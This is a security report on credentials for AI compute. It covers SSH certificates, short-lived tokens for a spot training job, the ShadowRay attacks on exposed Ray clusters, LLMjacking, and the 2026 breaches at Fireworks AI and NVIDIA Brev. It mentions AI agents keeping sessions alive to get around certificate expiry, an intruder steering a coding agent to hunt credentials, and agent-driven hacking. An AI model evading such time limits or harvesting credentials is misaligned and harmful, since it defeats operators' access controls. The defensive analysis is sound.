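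An SSH certificate is a signed file that contains a user's public key, the account names it is valid for and an expiry time. The cluster accepts a key only with a valid certificate from a signing authority it trusts, so it no longer keeps a permanent list of each user's public keys. Slides from Isambard (2024) describe the process at Isambard-AI, an AI supercomputer in Bristol, UK. The user logs in through an identity service with multi-factor authentication. The signing authority then looks up the user's projects in a central database and signs a short-lived certificate. The private key never leaves the user's computer.

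At BriCS, the centre that runs Isambard-AI, the certificates last 12 hours, according to its instructions, *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. The Swiss centre CSCS, which had also investigated illegal access in May 2020, signs keys for one day by default or one minute on request, and allows each user five a day. According to CSCS's *Using SSH*, users must connect through a gateway machine to reach any cluster, and a key that a user revokes stops working at once on all the centre's systems. Finland's CSC requires 24-hour certificates on its Roihu system.

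The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) instead lets users register a key for up to six months, but accepts it for only an hour after the last two-factor login. Automated work uses separate keys that can run only certain commands (bwHPC, 2020, the newsletter of the regional computing network). KIT had its two-factor login ready by August 2020. CSCS presented its own scheme to users in December 2022, and Freiburg's NEMO cluster did not make a second factor compulsory until November 2023.

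With one-day certificates, a private key copied in November 2019 would have been useless by the next day. The intruders would have had to target users who held valid certificates at the time, and could have moved only to centres that accepted those certificates. Certificates would not have fixed the flaw that gave the intruders root access.

A connection can stay open after the certificate used to start it expires. BriCS forbids sessions that keep running on its login machines after the user disconnects, because they would keep someone logged in indefinitely without a new certificate. The rule explicitly covers AI agents that try to get around the time limit.

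CSCS also offers service accounts for programs that must log in without a person. CSCS's *Service Accounts* describes how a program exchanges a stored key for a token, and the token for an SSH certificate that lasts one minute. A thief would have at most a minute to log in with a stolen certificate, but with the stored key could request new certificates until someone replaced the key. The arrangement works well if the stored key sits on one protected server, but a spot job would again put the key on all 116 machines.

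### The spot job without a stored key

In the conference talk *Attacking disjoined federation the old way*, Brillault (2020) asked whether moving to the cloud changes anything about such attacks. One useful difference is that a cloud platform starts the machines itself, so it can identify which customer and job each machine belongs to and confirm this to others. This is the basis of workload identity, which gives a running job an identity it can exchange for short-lived tokens.

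In the invented spot job, the AWS role already supplies temporary credentials, and only the storage service outside AWS still needs the long-lived key. The company could replace this key as follows, provided that its platform and the storage service both support the exchange:

1. Before the job starts, the company writes a rule at the storage service. Machines that its cloud platform identifies as part of this job may read the folder with the customer records and use the checkpoint path for this run, and nothing else.
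2. A new node starts from an image that contains no key. The platform gives it a signed statement with the job's name, the node's number, the intended recipient and an expiry time a few minutes away.
3. The training program sends the statement to the storage service's token issuer. The issuer checks the signature, recipient and expiry, finds the matching rule and returns a token that works for one hour.
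4. The program presents the token with each request for data. After 30 minutes it gets a new statement and exchanges it for a new token.
5. When AWS announces that it will take back the node, a controller program on a separate machine removes the node from the job. The platform stops issuing statements to it, and the controller asks the storage service to cancel the node's current token. If the service can't do that, the token keeps working until it expires.

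If the warning never arrives, the controller takes the same steps once the node stops responding. The 100 replacements need no human approval. Anyone who finds an old disk image or startup script learns the job's name but gets no working credential, although a log from the last hour could still contain a valid token. Some platforms can also require attestation, which is signed hardware evidence of the software a machine is running, before they release a key.

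The second half of the rule, "and nothing else", matters as much as the expiry. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, credentials reachable from one worker led to control of several of the company's clusters. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026), a security company's review of the first half of the year, describes a similar failure at a cloud-hosted AI development platform. Extortionists got into one Google Cloud service account, which is an account used by programs, and used it to extract thousands of secrets from several projects, including customers' credentials.

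### What a thief can do before the token expires

Suppose an intruder gets into a node at 10:00 on the third day, and AWS reclaims the node at 12:00. The node holds either a six-hour token issued at 09:00 or a one-hour token issued at 09:45. The intruder may copy the token and immediately lose access to the node, or stay and request a new token just before AWS reclaims it.

| Credential | Copied at 10:00, then access lost | Intruder stays until 12:00 |
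|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Works until someone revokes it | Works until someone revokes it |
| Six-hour token | Works until 15:00 | Works until almost 18:00 |
| One-hour token | Works until 10:45 | Works until almost 13:00 |

The last column applies if the issuer provides a new full-length token each time the node requests one. AWS's metadata service instead returns the existing role credential until shortly before it expires, so the intruder would probably leave with one that expires at 15:00.

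An attacker with a 45-minute token could copy both the customer records and the latest checkpoint, which takes about 20 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. To prevent this by expiry alone, the company would need tokens that last only a few minutes. A download in progress may continue after the token expires if the storage service checks the token only at the start of each request. As with the role credential, expiry mainly stops the attacker from coming back for later data.

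Short tokens also reduce the number of departed machines that still matter. A node that renews its token halfway through always holds one with between half and all of its life left, on average three quarters. With ten machines leaving each day, the average number of departed machines whose last token still works is:

Six-hour tokens: 10 ÷ 24 × 4.5 hours ≈ 1.9 machines

One-hour tokens: 10 ÷ 24 × 0.75 hours ≈ 0.3 machines

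With the long-lived key, the number reaches 100 by the end of the job.

### Tying a token to its network or machine

A storage service can reject a valid token when the request comes from outside an approved network. Mogull tested this on AWS after his other attempts to shut out a thief also cut off the legitimate program. He routed the machine's storage requests through a private connection inside Amazon's network and added a condition that rejected requests from anywhere else. The program kept working, but the thief's copy of the credentials failed. Mogull warns that the condition doesn't help if the attacker controls another machine on the same private network. The setup also adds cost, and a company that turns on the condition before setting up all the necessary connections will break its own programs.

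The 16 nodes could reach the second storage service through a gateway with a fixed address, and the service could accept requests only from that address. This would also make a thief easier to spot in the access log, where ten new addresses a day had made a thief look like another replacement node. A thief with a copied token would have to move the data out through the cluster's own network, where a limit on outgoing traffic can slow the transfer and somebody may notice it.

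An issuer can also tie a token to a particular machine. The node creates a private key in a security chip that doesn't release it, and the issuer writes the matching public key into the token. The node must prove that it has the private key for each request, so a copied token is useless without the chip. The Azure certificate that Trend Micro's researchers used from a computer elsewhere had no such protection. Many storage services don't support this method and accept any caller who presents a valid token.

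### Separate permissions for reading and writing

The training program only needs to read the customer records, so its token for that folder should be read-only. Its token for the checkpoint folder should let it create new files but not overwrite or delete old ones, so that an intruder can't use it to destroy earlier checkpoints or replace them with altered ones. Old checkpoints will then accumulate. If the job saves a 980 GB checkpoint every hour, it will produce 240 of them in ten days, or about 235 TB. A clean-up program on a separate machine can have permission to delete them.

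Nodes need to read a checkpoint only when the job restarts, about ten times a day. The issuer could give them a separate ten-minute read token each time. A thief who copied a node's credentials at a random moment would then have about a 7% chance of finding a valid read token (100 minutes out of 1,440). If each replacement node takes over the position of the one it replaces, the token can also be limited to that position's 61 GB of the checkpoint.

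These limits protect stored copies but do less against an intruder who controls a running node. The model's weights take up 140 GB and fit easily in the GPU memory of one node. Common training methods also bring the weights together on each node, one layer at a time. An intruder with root access may be able to collect them there without reading any checkpoint.

### Limiting access to the metadata service

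Attackers look for the metadata service because it gives the machine's credentials to any program that requests them. Wiz describes malware from June 2026 that collected cloud identities from the metadata services of Google Cloud and Azure. In another case, an intruder instructed a coding agent in plain English to search for stored credentials and try to reach AWS's metadata service.

The team can block access to the service for everything on the node except the small program that renews tokens. The containers that load data or run researchers' code then receive only the token they need. AWS also has a newer version of the service that requires a program to open a session before it can request credentials. This defeats a common attack that tricks a web application into fetching an internal address. The team has to turn off the older version, or an attacker can use it instead. An intruder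 with root rights can still remove the block or take the token from the memory of the program that holds it.

### An intruder who stays on the node

While an intruder controls a live node, the platform can't distinguish their requests from the job's, so it keeps issuing statements and the intruder keeps exchanging them for tokens. Expiry therefore starts to protect the company only after it has removed the intruder or discarded the machine. Wiz reports that TeamPCP, a group that spread malicious software packages through hundreds of organisations, stole identity tokens of this kind from the memory of machines that were building software.

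The logs can help detect a thief who uses the tokens elsewhere. Amazon's Python library includes the operating system's name in its requests, and Wiz saw credentials from a Linux machine used in requests from Windows. The same requests can show that somebody entered the credentials into a script by hand. Wiz considers these two signs together almost free of false alarms. A careful thief could use Linux and change the text the library sends, so the absence of these signs doesn't rule out theft.

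### The token issuer as a target and a point of failure

Expiring credentials make every node depend on a few central services. Someone who steals the key that the platform uses to sign statements of a job's identity can impersonate any job, and someone who steals an SSH signing authority's key can create a login for any user. An attacker may find it easier to change the rules that decide who gets access. In a case that Wiz investigated, an attacker added an outside domain to an organisation's list of trusted domains, gave an external account access to a project, and undid both changes within thirty minutes. A company should therefore let very few people edit these rules and set up an alert for every edit.

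The issuer may also stop working. A node that renews its one-hour token after 30 minutes can keep working through any outage shorter than 30 minutes. A six-hour token renewed at the halfway point allows three hours. Programs may leave less time than this. Mogull found that Amazon's Python library looked for new credentials only 15 minutes before the old ones expired.

| | Six-hour token | One-hour token |
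|---|---|---|
| Renewal after | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Renewals by 16 nodes in ten days | 1,280 | 7,680 |
| Outage that every running node survives | Up to 3 hours | Up to 30 minutes |

The training program shouldn't stop at the first failed renewal. It can retry at growing intervals, continue training on the data it has already loaded, and keep the next checkpoint on local disks until storage is available again. Nodes should also renew at slightly different times, or all 16 may fail together and then overwhelm the issuer when it comes back online.

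A replacement node has no old token to fall back on, so it can't start during an outage. If there are ten independent reclaims a day, there is about a 70% chance that at least one happens during a three-hour outage, and the other 15 nodes then have to wait. The stored key didn't have this weakness, which is one reason a team may be reluctant to give it up.

### Revocation

An issuer often cannot cancel a token, because many services check only its signature and expiry time, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. In 2023 EGI's security team tested how well 58 research centres could contain an attack, using a harmless imitation of a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). *Security operations* (Gabriel, 2023) reports a significant delay between when an organisation disabled the attackers' identity and when their tokens stopped working. Virtual machines that the attackers had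 already started kept running, and local staff had to stop them separately.

Services can solve this by checking a list of cancelled tokens, but then every request depends on one more system. Alternatively, tokens can be so short-lived that waiting for them to expire is acceptable. When a node is reclaimed, the company in the example can block it immediately where the storage service allows this, and elsewhere wait up to an hour for its tokens to expire.

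When an intruder is still on a machine, it is safer to disconnect the machine from the network and its storage before revoking its credentials, because some of TeamPCP's later malware deleted files when a token was revoked. Teams running spot jobs can do this quickly, since they already expect to lose machines.

Long-lived credentials need revocation most, because thieves don't have to use them right away. Wiz found that other groups were using credentials from the supply-chain attacks of early 2026 months after the theft. Access tokens stolen in May were used weeks later in a wave of data thefts, probably by different groups. In at least one extortion case, the criminals first got in with a key that TeamPCP had stolen. Thieves tested some credentials within hours, by which time most one-hour tokens would have expired.

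On 27 May 2026, somebody published a configuration file containing the master key to LiteLLM's system for running AI agents. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used program that connects applications to AI models, noticed quickly, removed the file from the public code repository and put the exposed keys on a list for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after it was published.

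With the key, the attacker obtained a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. Proposing changes needs few permissions, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave full access to all its repositories. The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens and on 21 October published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. That version was available from Python's public package index for about an hour and three quarters.

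A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to speed up bug fixes, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

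## ShadowRay: attacks on clusters that run Ray

Expiring credentials help little on a cluster where an outsider can start programs without logging in. Ray, a free program that many AI teams use to run their work, had no built-in login until November 2025. Its developer, Anyscale, expected users to keep strangers off the network. Many users didn't, and attackers have been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023.

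### Why Ray runs any code it receives

Ray runs Python programs across many machines. A researcher marks the parts of a program that can run at the same time, and Ray sends them to nodes with free processors or GPUs and collects the results. Teams use it to prepare data, test training settings in parallel, train models and serve them to users.

Researchers often submit this work from their own computers through a job interface on the cluster's main node, which runs the commands they send. A web dashboard on the same node shows the machines, the jobs and their logs. Research code changes daily, so Ray has no list of permitted programs to check a job against. According to *Security*, a page in Ray's documentation, the software doesn't distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit (malware that hides itself on a system). Without a login or a network barrier, anybody who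 can reach the interface can run code on the cluster. Ray also doesn't separate the jobs on one cluster from each other.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Bishop Fox warned that on AWS an intruder could obtain highly privileged cloud credentials, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Anyscale fixed four of the flaws but refused to treat the fifth, the missing login on the job interface, as a flaw. The missing login is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

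Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run code, and that the company had told users in its documentation to run Ray only on a strictly controlled network. It accepted that a login would be useful, but postponed adding one because the work was complicated and might break existing programs.

Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running applications, replied that Ray's own guide and tools for Kubernetes encouraged users to expose the dashboard on all of a machine's network connections. The dashboard was then reachable from the internet if any of those connections was. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not heard of the job interface. Anyscale was right about what it had promised, but someone who copied the official examples could easily go against its warning without having read it.

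The catalogue marks contested entries as "disputed" without deciding who is right, and many security scanners skip them. In March 2024 Google's OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, didn't list the Ray flaw. OSV now lists it, but the entry, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), gives 2.49.2 as the last affected version. Ray had no built-in login before version 2.52.0, so a scanner that relies on this entry could wrongly report the versions in between as safe.

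Anyscale changed its position slowly. After Oligo told it about the attacks in 2024, Anyscale still spoke of misconfigured clusters, but it released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. Anyscale warned that a clean result didn't guarantee the ports were closed, because a firewall might forward traffic in ways the tool couldn't detect. Three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam (2025) announced a login based on a shared token in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Saglam described the login as something users could opt out of, though at first they had to switch it on. According to the Ray documentation of November 2026, the login is on by default for clusters on a single machine from version 2.59, with some exceptions, and for all clusters from version 2.61.

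### What Oligo found in 2024 and 2025

Oligo's first report, in March 2024, described hundreds of compromised clusters. Most contained a cryptocurrency miner or a reverse shell, which is a connection from the hijacked machine that gives the attacker a command line on it. Ray keeps a history of its jobs, so Oligo could read many of the attackers' commands in the exposed dashboards. The oldest reverse shell dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw entered the catalogue.

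The second report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025), attributes the new campaign to different attackers, who called themselves IronErn440.

| | What attackers did | What was within their reach | What Oligo inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Mined cryptocurrency, opened reverse shells, read files of scrambled passwords | Keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack; database and cloud credentials; SSH keys; models in use | An established group was probably responsible |
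| 2025 | Mined cryptocurrency, opened reverse shells, stole database credentials, added their own SSH key, attacked other clusters and websites | Cloud credentials, models, source code, user data | AI had written much of the malware; the campaign may have begun in September 2024 |

The 2025 attackers found their victims by sending a small test job to Ray dashboards across the internet. Any server that ran the job contacted an address the attackers were watching, which let them identify it. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every node. They then used the hijacked clusters to search for more victims.

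The malware fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and five days later they were operating from its competitor, GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

### How many clusters were exposed

In 2024, Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It noted that one GPU machine on AWS could cost $858,480 a year, so about 1,160 of the most expensive machines would reach that sum. The estimate covers the value of the equipment, not what the attackers earned or the victims lost.

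Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, made an independent count in the same week and found 315 Ray hosts (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024), whereas Oligo wrote of thousands of exposed servers. The two figures may be compatible if Oligo counted individual nodes, because a cluster with dozens of machines has only one dashboard.

Oligo reported more than 230,000 exposed servers in November 2025, based on data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of targets.

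Other accounts add little independent evidence. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, relies on Oligo alone for the first campaign. Wiz's entry on the second campaign follows Oligo's account closely, except that it lists proprietary models and datasets as stolen, while Oligo wrote only that the attackers could have stolen them.

### One way in, and everything the job can use

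On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a connection to shared storage with a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They put its unpacked size at petabytes, which is hard to believe because it would require compression of more than 4,000 to 1. The attackers had come in through the job interface and could read the archive without a second break-in, because the server already had access to it. Copying it over a 10 Gbit/s connection would take just over three minutes.

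The hypothetical spot job would have the same problem if the company ran it with Ray and left the interface open. A stranger could then run a job on every node with the same access as the training program. That job could use the GPUs, read the customer records, copy the half-trained model and take the storage key. The training program needs all of these, and Ray cannot keep them from another job on the same cluster.

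Credentials left on a cluster can extend the damage beyond it. The database credentials stolen in 2025 gave full control of a database behind a live application. In 2024 Oligo found private SSH keys that would give access to other machines made from the same image, and Hugging Face tokens that allowed their holder to replace a company's published models. A replaced model could have harmed anyone who downloaded it, though Oligo reported no case of this.

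### Why mining is what people notice

Mining means doing huge numbers of calculations in return for cryptocurrency. On rented machines it rarely earns enough to cover the electricity, but a thief doesn't pay for the machines or the electricity. Mining also works on machines without GPUs. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a compromised cluster of more than a thousand nodes that would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent, which is less than 50 cents an hour per node. They put the price of a single A100, an NVIDIA training GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of these nodes can't have had one.

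A miner is hard to hide because it has to keep running. Some attackers limited their miner to about 60% of the processors and named it after an ordinary system process. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity although the miner was using 23.9 GB of GPU memory. But other clusters ran at 99% or 100%, and 28 of 65 antivirus products detected one of the miners. Miners also join pools, which combine many machines' work and share the income, and some pools publish rankings. In 2024 Oligo found one attacker in 148th place out of 3,216, and in 2025 the attackers reached first place in a pool with more than 100 members.

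The 2025 malware searched for rival mining programs, stopped them and blocked their mining pools. It could also stop any other program that used more than a quarter of a processor, which might well be the victim's own work.

Copying a model leaves far fewer visible signs than mining, since a transfer of a few minutes looks like a node loading a checkpoint. Ray's job history might contain the command, but only until someone deletes the cluster. The many reports of mining are therefore weak evidence that attackers left the models alone. According to Techzine, Google has reported that organisations' own AI models have been stolen, and that a group linked to China runs freely available models on hijacked machines so that no AI company can monitor its requests. On a GPU node, the group's activity would be difficult to tell from normal inference.

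Some miners now also imitate AI work. In the first half of 2026, Wiz saw attackers install miners on model-serving systems at several providers, and one miner displayed a fake message about a training job. Wiz also found that activity against AI infrastructure had roughly doubled from the previous six months.

### Theft of model access

A stolen key to an AI service can cost its owner far more per hour than a cluster hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. On 2 November 2026, Google and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published a report on "LLMjacking", the use of AI models at someone else's expense. Google's Jamie Collier calls it the new cryptocurrency mining, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). The theft of METR's key was a case of LLMjacking.

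In some incidents Mandiant investigated in 2026, charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. The thousand-node cluster would take three or four months to cost that much.

The attacker was supplying Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models for about $60 a month without a usage limit. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Google expects criminals to prefer this business to cryptocurrency mining.

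An intruder who has copied an OpenAI key from a Ray cluster can keep using it after being removed from the cluster. The owner may notice this theft sooner than mining, because the charges jump within hours, but only if someone is watching them. In several of Mandiant's cases, the company's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. Another attacker kept creating and deleting accounts used by programs to get around request limits, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

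The two kinds of theft can also overlap. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case from an earlier Google report in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account with a GitHub token a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder requested a larger NVIDIA GPU quota and ran an AI system on the company's data at the company's expense.

### What each defence would have stopped

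Keeping Ray's job interface and dashboard off the internet would have stopped both campaigns at the first step, and researchers can still use the interface and dashboard through an encrypted tunnel. The same precaution applies to monitoring tools, which GPU providers have also left exposed. This precaution doesn't protect the cluster from someone already on the internal network, and it may not be enough against a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, an attacker can exploit that flaw through a web browser, without direct network access to Ray. The US cyber-defence agency CISA confirmed in August 2026 that attackers were using it and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Ray version 2.52.0 fixes the flaw.

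Requiring a login would have blocked the attackers' jobs even on a cluster open to the internet. Ray's login token is weak protection, though. All nodes and users of a cluster share the same token, it never expires, and Ray by default stores it unencrypted in a file in the user's home directory. An intruder who copies the file from one node can submit jobs until someone restarts the cluster with a new token. On Kubernetes, Ray can instead check each user's permissions.

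Giving each team its own cluster would have limited what the attackers could reach through one open interface, though it would not have kept them out. Ray's documentation recommends separate clusters for any jobs that need to be kept apart. But separate clusters leave more GPUs idle, which sharing was meant to avoid.

Narrower permissions would have made the stolen credentials less useful. A training job rarely needs full control of a live database or administrator rights on Kubernetes, yet Oligo found both kinds of access on compromised clusters. If each job had used short-lived tokens limited to its own folders, a thief would also have had little to use later. Narrower permissions would not have hindered the miners, which need only a processor and a connection to their pool.

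Outbound filtering lets nodes connect only to approved addresses. It would have blocked the reverse shells and the connections to mining pools, and kept hijacked clusters from attacking others. The attackers' test job would also have failed to report back, so they might never have learned that the cluster was open. But much of the malware came from GitLab and GitHub, which many teams allow because they fetch their own code from them. To block those sites, a team has to keep copies of the code it needs on an internal server.

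## Fireworks AI and NVIDIA Brev, October 2026: breaches through the provider

In October 2026, intruders breached two providers, Fireworks AI and NVIDIA's Brev platform. Customers could not have kept them out by closing their own machines to the internet, as Ray's users could have. Two breaches at Fireworks exposed customers' credentials, datasets and unfinished models. At Brev, intruders may have obtained SSH keys to customers' machines.

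### The two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers, some of whom also use it for training. On 6 October it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. The credentials belonged to an employee, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, but that it had found no sign of access to customers' models, datasets or personal information (TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*).

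The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorized workload there, which exposed more customer data, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks noticed and stopped them the same day. By then they had gained access to tens of thousands of files, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Greig's article doesn't name the provider or explain how the criminals got in.

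On 9 November Fireworks published a much longer list of losses. The losses from both breaches included account and billing information, and the intruders in the second breach also obtained datasets and internal company data. Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which attributed the first breach to a well-known group that steals for money.

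TechRadar quotes Fireworks as finding "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. UNN, again citing Bloomberg, connects these models to the first breach. Cybernews lists model weights among the compromised data without assigning them to either breach. "Impact" could mean that somebody copied the models or only that they could have. "Incomplete" could describe a model still in training or files with parts missing. A thief who got both a half-trained model and its dataset could finish the training themselves.

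### Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three well-known customers have described what they lost. The figures in the table come from Inc. Russia for Uber, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) for Notion, and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* for the coding tool Cursor.

| Customer | What the intruders reached | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers | Nearly 150,000 drivers notified |
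| Notion | Transcripts of chats with its AI assistant | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |
| Cursor | Records of coding sessions, some containing credentials | Fewer than 0.05% of users |

Fireworks told Uber about the first breach on 9 October. The attacker had used the stolen credentials to get into Uber's account at Fireworks, and by 13 October investigators had confirmed that the attacker accessed personal information there (Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers' personal information in third-party breach*). On 7 November, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still cited the bulletin in which Fireworks reported finding no evidence of access to models or training data. Fireworks says it notified all affected customers directly, but anyone relying on the public bulletin would have underestimated the breach for a month.

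Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives a timeline. Fireworks told Notion of the intrusion on the evening of 2 November, and the companies at first believed it involved only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its files at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have real customer records, and the list of stolen data was final two days later.

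The transcripts contained no authors' names or workspace numbers, so most could not be linked to a customer. But they contained everything users had typed, which may have included passwords and keys. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the intruders reached Fireworks' development system through the cloud provider. If so, Notion deleted its files ten days after the intruders had reached them. The mistake about synthetic data suggests that Fireworks did not know exactly what its development machines held.

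Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where the two companies exchanged data. The intruders stole this key from Fireworks and copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agents. Some records contained credentials, which gave the intruders access to several of Cursor's internal tools (Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*). Cursor noticed, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the intruders already had a credential that let them publish software in Cursor's extension marketplace.

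On 29 October the attackers used it to publish a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which was available for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 users. The extension tried to give the attackers remote access, but according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, Cursor said a key step required administrator rights and would have failed on most machines.

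The stolen key was read-only, like the one recommended for the customer records in the spot job, so the intruders couldn't change the shared data. But they could still read the credentials in the files, which was all they needed for the rest of the attack. Cursor could have reduced the damage by removing credentials from the records before sharing them, or by deleting old records, since most dated from 2025.

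In early November, the connection between the Fireworks breach and the tampered extension was still a preliminary claim by Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition. Cursor confirmed the connection in its 13 November report.

### SSH keys at Brev

Brev is NVIDIA's platform for developers who work on cloud machines. When it sets up a machine for a customer, it installs an SSH key for connecting to it. NVIDIA found unauthorized activity on the platform between 4 and 20 October and told affected customers that the intruders might have seen stored information, including this key. It replaced the keys and updated customers' machines, and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It did not say how the intruders got in or whether they reached customers' data, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*.

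A copied public key would be harmless, so the replacement suggests that private keys were at risk. Someone with a private key and a machine's address could have logged in directly. Such a login might appear only in the machine's own records, which NVIDIA may not have been able to see. "No evidence of misuse" therefore does not rule out that someone used the keys.

Replacing the keys also doesn't remove anything an intruder left behind. At METR, the attacker added an SSH key to get back in later. An intruder could have done the same on a Brev machine during those 16 days, and the added key would still work after NVIDIA replaced its own. Customers who kept their machines should look for unfamiliar SSH keys and for logins since 4 October from addresses they don't recognise.

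### A key to every customer's machine

NVIDIA was able to update customers' machines because its platform already had standing access to them, meaning permission to enter that remains in force when nobody is using it. Providers keep such access so that their staff and automated tools can install drivers, investigate faults and repair nodes at night without waiting for the customer. A provider can set this up by adding its own public key to the list of keys that each machine accepts. That key keeps working even if the customer replaces its own keys every day.

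Suppose the company with the spot job has followed all the earlier advice, so its staff log in with 12-hour certificates and its nodes use workload identity to get one-hour tokens. If the cloud provider also has a root key to every machine, an intruder who steals that key can enter a node, take the current token from memory, and read the customer records and the model. The intruder loses access when the provider reclaims the node, but the replacement accepts the same key. Over ten days the key would open all 116 machines. The company can't revoke the key centrally and may not know it exists.

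Nanos and colleagues found such a key on one of the clusters they tested in 2026. They could log in as root on the GPU nodes, and the provider confirmed that it used shared root logins across the cluster. The provider's own infrastructure key opened every node without a password. No firewall was active on the nodes, so little would have stopped someone who had the key and could reach the network. The analysts don't say whether the key also opened other customers' clusters. One bad design they describe as common at neoclouds lets provider employees see customers' logs and monitoring data without permission.

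A provider without a login on the machine can still have the same power over it if the provider controls the software that starts jobs or the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that manages the server even when it is off. An intruder who controls the BMC can usually restart the server from a different disk. Removing the provider's SSH key does not block either of these routes.

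### Fourteen platforms in five weeks

The Fireworks and Brev breaches were part of a longer series. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), published by Wiz on 30 October, listed nine platforms that had disclosed incidents that month. Wiz later added Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack, kernel.sh and Blacksmith, bringing the total to 14 by early November. According to Infobae, Wiz had also seen unconfirmed social-media reports of an attack on RunPod, which rents out GPUs.

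Many of the intruders were looking for environment variables, as in the Railway breach, also on the list. Allam (2026) announced in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had read the environment variables of some of Trigger.dev's customers. Northflank, which hosts applications, told its customers to assume that all of their environment variables were compromised. The OpenCode breach exposed the AI keys that users had stored in its console, and some users reported unauthorized charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 (Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026)). Zeabur, another of the 14, announced that it would close because of its breach.

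The intruder at Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure provider, also started in a development environment, as at Fireworks. Somebody had set up a monitoring dashboard for testing, left it open to the internet and kept the default administrator password. The attacker got in on 26 October, found machine credentials that also worked in production, and reached production three days later. Chainstack detected the intrusion on 31 October and said the attacker had used ARTEX, a system of AI agents for hacking (The Block, *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained*, 2026). On 23 November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described explosive growth in successful attacks by such agents over the previous three weeks.

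Wiz found no flaw common to all the breaches and not enough evidence to blame one group. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a swarm of agents, but separate criminals can use the same tools. Intruders repeatedly found many customers' keys in one place. The count of breaches can't be used to estimate how often providers of GPU machines are breached, because it depends on what companies disclose and includes coding tools and application hosts as well as GPU services.

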